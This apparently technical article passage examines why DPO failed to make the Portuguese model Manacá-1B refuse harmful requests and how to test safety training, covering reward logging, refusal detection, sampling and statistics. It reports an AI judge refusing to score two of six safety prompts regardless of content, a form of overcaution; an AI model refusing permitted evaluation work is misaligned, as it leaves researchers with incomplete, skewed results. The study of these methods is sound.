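Of these records, only the log probability of the preferred responses can reveal displacement. But a fall doesn't show which responses became more likely, and in the filtered SORRY-Bench runs, refusals rose even though this log probability fell. A rise also doesn't show that the model has started to refuse.

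### Three DPO attempts on Manacá-1B

Manacá-1B is a 1.72-billion-parameter model trained from scratch for Brazilian Portuguese at Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing. After instruction tuning, it complied with almost every harmful request. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, October 2026) describes three failed attempts to fix this with DPO, two using the first generation of the chat model and one using the second.

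The first attempt used pairs from the harmful part of GigaVerbo, a Portuguese dataset, and none of the responses came from Manacá. The researchers concluded that the model had over-optimized instead of improving.

For the second attempt, they generated pairs with the model itself and set a good refusal against the harmful answer it had actually given. These were all mixed pairs, the kind that should work best. They trained twice with a $\beta$ of 0.1:

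| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Updates | 24 | 153 |
| Logged reward of preferred responses | about 0 | +0.85 |
| Logged margin | about 0.006 | 1.03 |
| Reward accuracy | 0.56 | about 1.0 |
| Refusals on new harmful prompts | no effect | 0 of 16 |

The second round had nearly perfect accuracy, yet the model refused none of the 16 new prompts. Its answers didn't change on four of its training prompts either, so this was not a failure to generalize. Training had changed only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and merging an adapter into a model can round away small changes. The researchers ruled out this cause by testing the model with the adapter kept separate, where it still complied.

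The third attempt used about 28,400 ready-made pairs of harmless and harmful responses, along with a second public dataset. Menezes and colleagues report the same conclusion but give no figures.

SFT on refusals, mixed with helpful answers and general data, finally worked. For the first generation, Hugging Face's *Manacá-1B-Instruct* page lists a rise in refusals of new harmful prompts from 0% to 75%, and in needless refusals from 2.9% to 8.8%. The second generation's refusals rose from roughly 1–3% of 218 harmful prompts to 97.2%. The model could therefore learn to refuse, but the SFT data differed from the DPO pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function.

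### Why near-perfect accuracy left the answers unchanged

During training, the software scores a response by feeding it to the model and recording the probability of each token given the response's earlier tokens. When the model writes freely, its own first token largely determines whether it begins a refusal. Menezes and colleagues argue that comparing two given responses doesn't test how the model would begin its own, and that a small dataset may not overcome a strong tendency to comply.

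The first token's probability is part of the total, but the total can hide it. Suppose a refusal has a log probability of −30, with −7 from the first token and −23 from the rest. By the usual definition, a logged reward of +0.85 means that the preferred responses gained an average of 8.5. This gain could be divided in very different ways:

| Gain on the first token | Gain on later tokens | Probability of the first token |
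|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 0.09% |
| 1.0 | 7.5 | 0.25% |
| 6.5 | 2.0 | 61% |

The training records would be identical in the last two rows, but only the last model would often begin to refuse.

An experiment by Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) supports the emphasis on early tokens. They blended a base Llama-3.1-8B model's predictions with those of a safety-trained model at the start of each answer, then let the base model write the rest alone. Blending over the first three steps raised refusals on AdvBench from 30.4% to 92.7%.

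The explanation is plausible for Manacá, but the researchers don't report the first-token probabilities that would confirm it. The training may instead have been too weak to change the answers. They call a margin of 1.0 perfect, but a pair with a margin of 1.03 still has a loss of about 0.31, and adapters usually need higher learning rates than full training does.

In any case, this was a different failure from displacement:

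| | Llama on SORRY-Bench | Manacá, second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Main type of pair | same-type | mixed |
| Change in log probability, preferred responses | −48.1 | about +8.5 |
| Refusals before DPO | 74.4% | about 0% |
| Refusals after DPO | 33.4% | 0 of 16 |

In both cases, only sampled answers revealed the failure. Llama lost refusals it already had. Manacá never learned to refuse, and removing same-type pairs could not have helped it because there were none.

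### What the test counts as a refusal

Searching for stock refusal phrases takes little effort but misses refusals worded differently. In the final Manacá test, the search found no such phrase in 6 of 218 answers. People who read those six found four refusals with unexpected wording and one harmful answer, and Menezes and colleagues don't explain the sixth. They put the true rate of harmful compliance at 1 in 218, but the audit they describe covered only those six answers. The true rate could be higher, because any harmful answer that opened with a stock apology would be among the other 212.

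When Chawla and colleagues steered a math model for only six steps, it began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer, so they had to extend the steering to 20 steps. DPO could plausibly have the same effect if it changed little beyond the opening words. A judge should therefore read the whole answer.

A judge that only decides whether an answer is harmful accepts nonsense as safe, as it did in the Hausa study. For the base Llama-3.1-8B model, phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 16.9%, while judges rated 49.1% of answers as safe. Chawla and colleagues attribute the gap to incoherent or repetitive text. Both numbers are worth recording, because if the gap widens during training, the model is either refusing in new words or becoming incoherent, and reading a few answers will show which.

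Judges can also fail to return a score. Claude, acting as the judge in one Manacá test, refused to score two of six safety prompts no matter what the tested model had written. The averages covered only the other four prompts without noting the omission, and the same problem affected eight earlier reports from the project. The wording of the judge's instructions can also change the results. Menezes and colleagues cite a study by Zhang in which changing the judge's prompt changed the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points. A comparison before and after DPO therefore needs the same judge with the same instructions.

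### Samples, temperature and new prompts

Tests that use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, can miss a large drop in refusals. Suppose the first token settles whether the model refuses, and the probability of the refusing token falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Greedy decoding gives a refusal both times, while users who get sampled answers see refusals drop from 90% to 60%. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) measured performance at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0 for a similar reason. A safety test should at least include the temperature that users will get.

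With one sample per prompt, a refusal rate of 90% could mean that the model complies with every prompt one time in ten, or that it always complies with one prompt in ten. An attacker who can retry benefits much more in the first case, because every prompt eventually works. Sampling each prompt several times distinguishes the two cases, and Halloran's rule of counting only prompts refused every time is one way to report the results.

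Testing on both training prompts and new prompts helps distinguish failed training from poor generalization. If refusals don't rise even on the training prompts, as with Manacá, the training failed. If they rise there but not on new prompts, the model hasn't generalized. A random split of one benchmark is a weak test of generalization because the two halves contain similar requests, so some test prompts should come from topics or attack styles absent from the training data.

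### How many prompts a comparison needs

With one answer per prompt, the 95% margin of error for a refusal rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a refusal rate of 74%, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points with 65 prompts, the size of the SORRY-Bench test set, and about 4.5 points with the 370 training prompts. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 1,850 prompts. Any of these tests would clearly show a 41-point drop, but a 5-point loss like those in the Arabic models would fall within the margin of error with 65 prompts.

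The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For Manacá's 0 refusals out of 16, it gives a margin of error of zero, which can't be right for so small a sample. The Wilson interval, which Menezes and colleagues used for their larger tests, extends from 0% to about 19%. Their second attempt therefore rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

A developer can learn more from the same prompts by comparing the two models' responses to each one. Suppose a model refuses 48 of 65 prompts before DPO and 40 afterward. If the two sets of results are treated as separate samples, the 12-point drop has a margin of error of about 16 points. But the prompt-by-prompt comparison might show that the model stopped refusing ten prompts and started refusing two. If training had made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur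 only about 4% of the time. This method is called McNemar's test. The Manacá researchers expanded their safety test from 16 to 218 prompts partly so that they could use it.

None of these calculations accounts for errors by the judge or differences between training runs. Those differences can be large, as they were among the Llama runs on Arabic data.

### Checks for a safety DPO run

The following sequence would catch both kinds of failure. The support for each step varies.

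1. Before training, label both responses to every harmful prompt and count the mixed pairs, the pairs of two refusals and the pairs of two harmful answers. The evidence for this step is good, because training on either kind of same-type pair lowered refusals in both of Razin and colleagues' models. Nobody has established what share of such pairs is safe, so any cutoff is a guess.

2. Test the starting model on several hundred harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, with several samples each. Include some training prompts. The number of prompts follows from the sampling error, and the harmless prompts are necessary because several safety DPO runs made models refuse too much.

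3. During training, log the probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses separately, and split them by type of pair. Experiments support this as a warning sign, but not as a measure of safety. Logging the first few tokens on their own is an inference from the Manacá runs and the steering experiment.

4. Sample from several checkpoints, including early ones. In a 12-update run, these could be updates 1, 3, 6 and 12. Chen and colleagues saw the win rate rise and fall within one run, but Razin and colleagues measured refusals only before and after training. That refusals follow a similar path is an inference.

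5. Compare each checkpoint with the starting model prompt by prompt, using the same judge and sampling settings. Read the answers that changed, along with a random sample of those labeled as refusals. The Manacá audit shows the value of reading answers that a phrase search rejects. Reading apparent refusals as well is a precaution based on the math model that refused and then complied.

6. Repeat the training with another random seed before relying on a small gain. The variation among the Llama runs on SORRY-Bench and in Arabic supports this directly.

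The results also suggest what to change in the next run, though no study has tested these choices as a procedure. If the model refuses less often and the preferred refusals lose probability, it would be sensible to leave out the same-type pairs. If the preferred refusals gain probability but the model still complies, SFT on refusals is a better next step, since it worked for Manacá after DPO failed.
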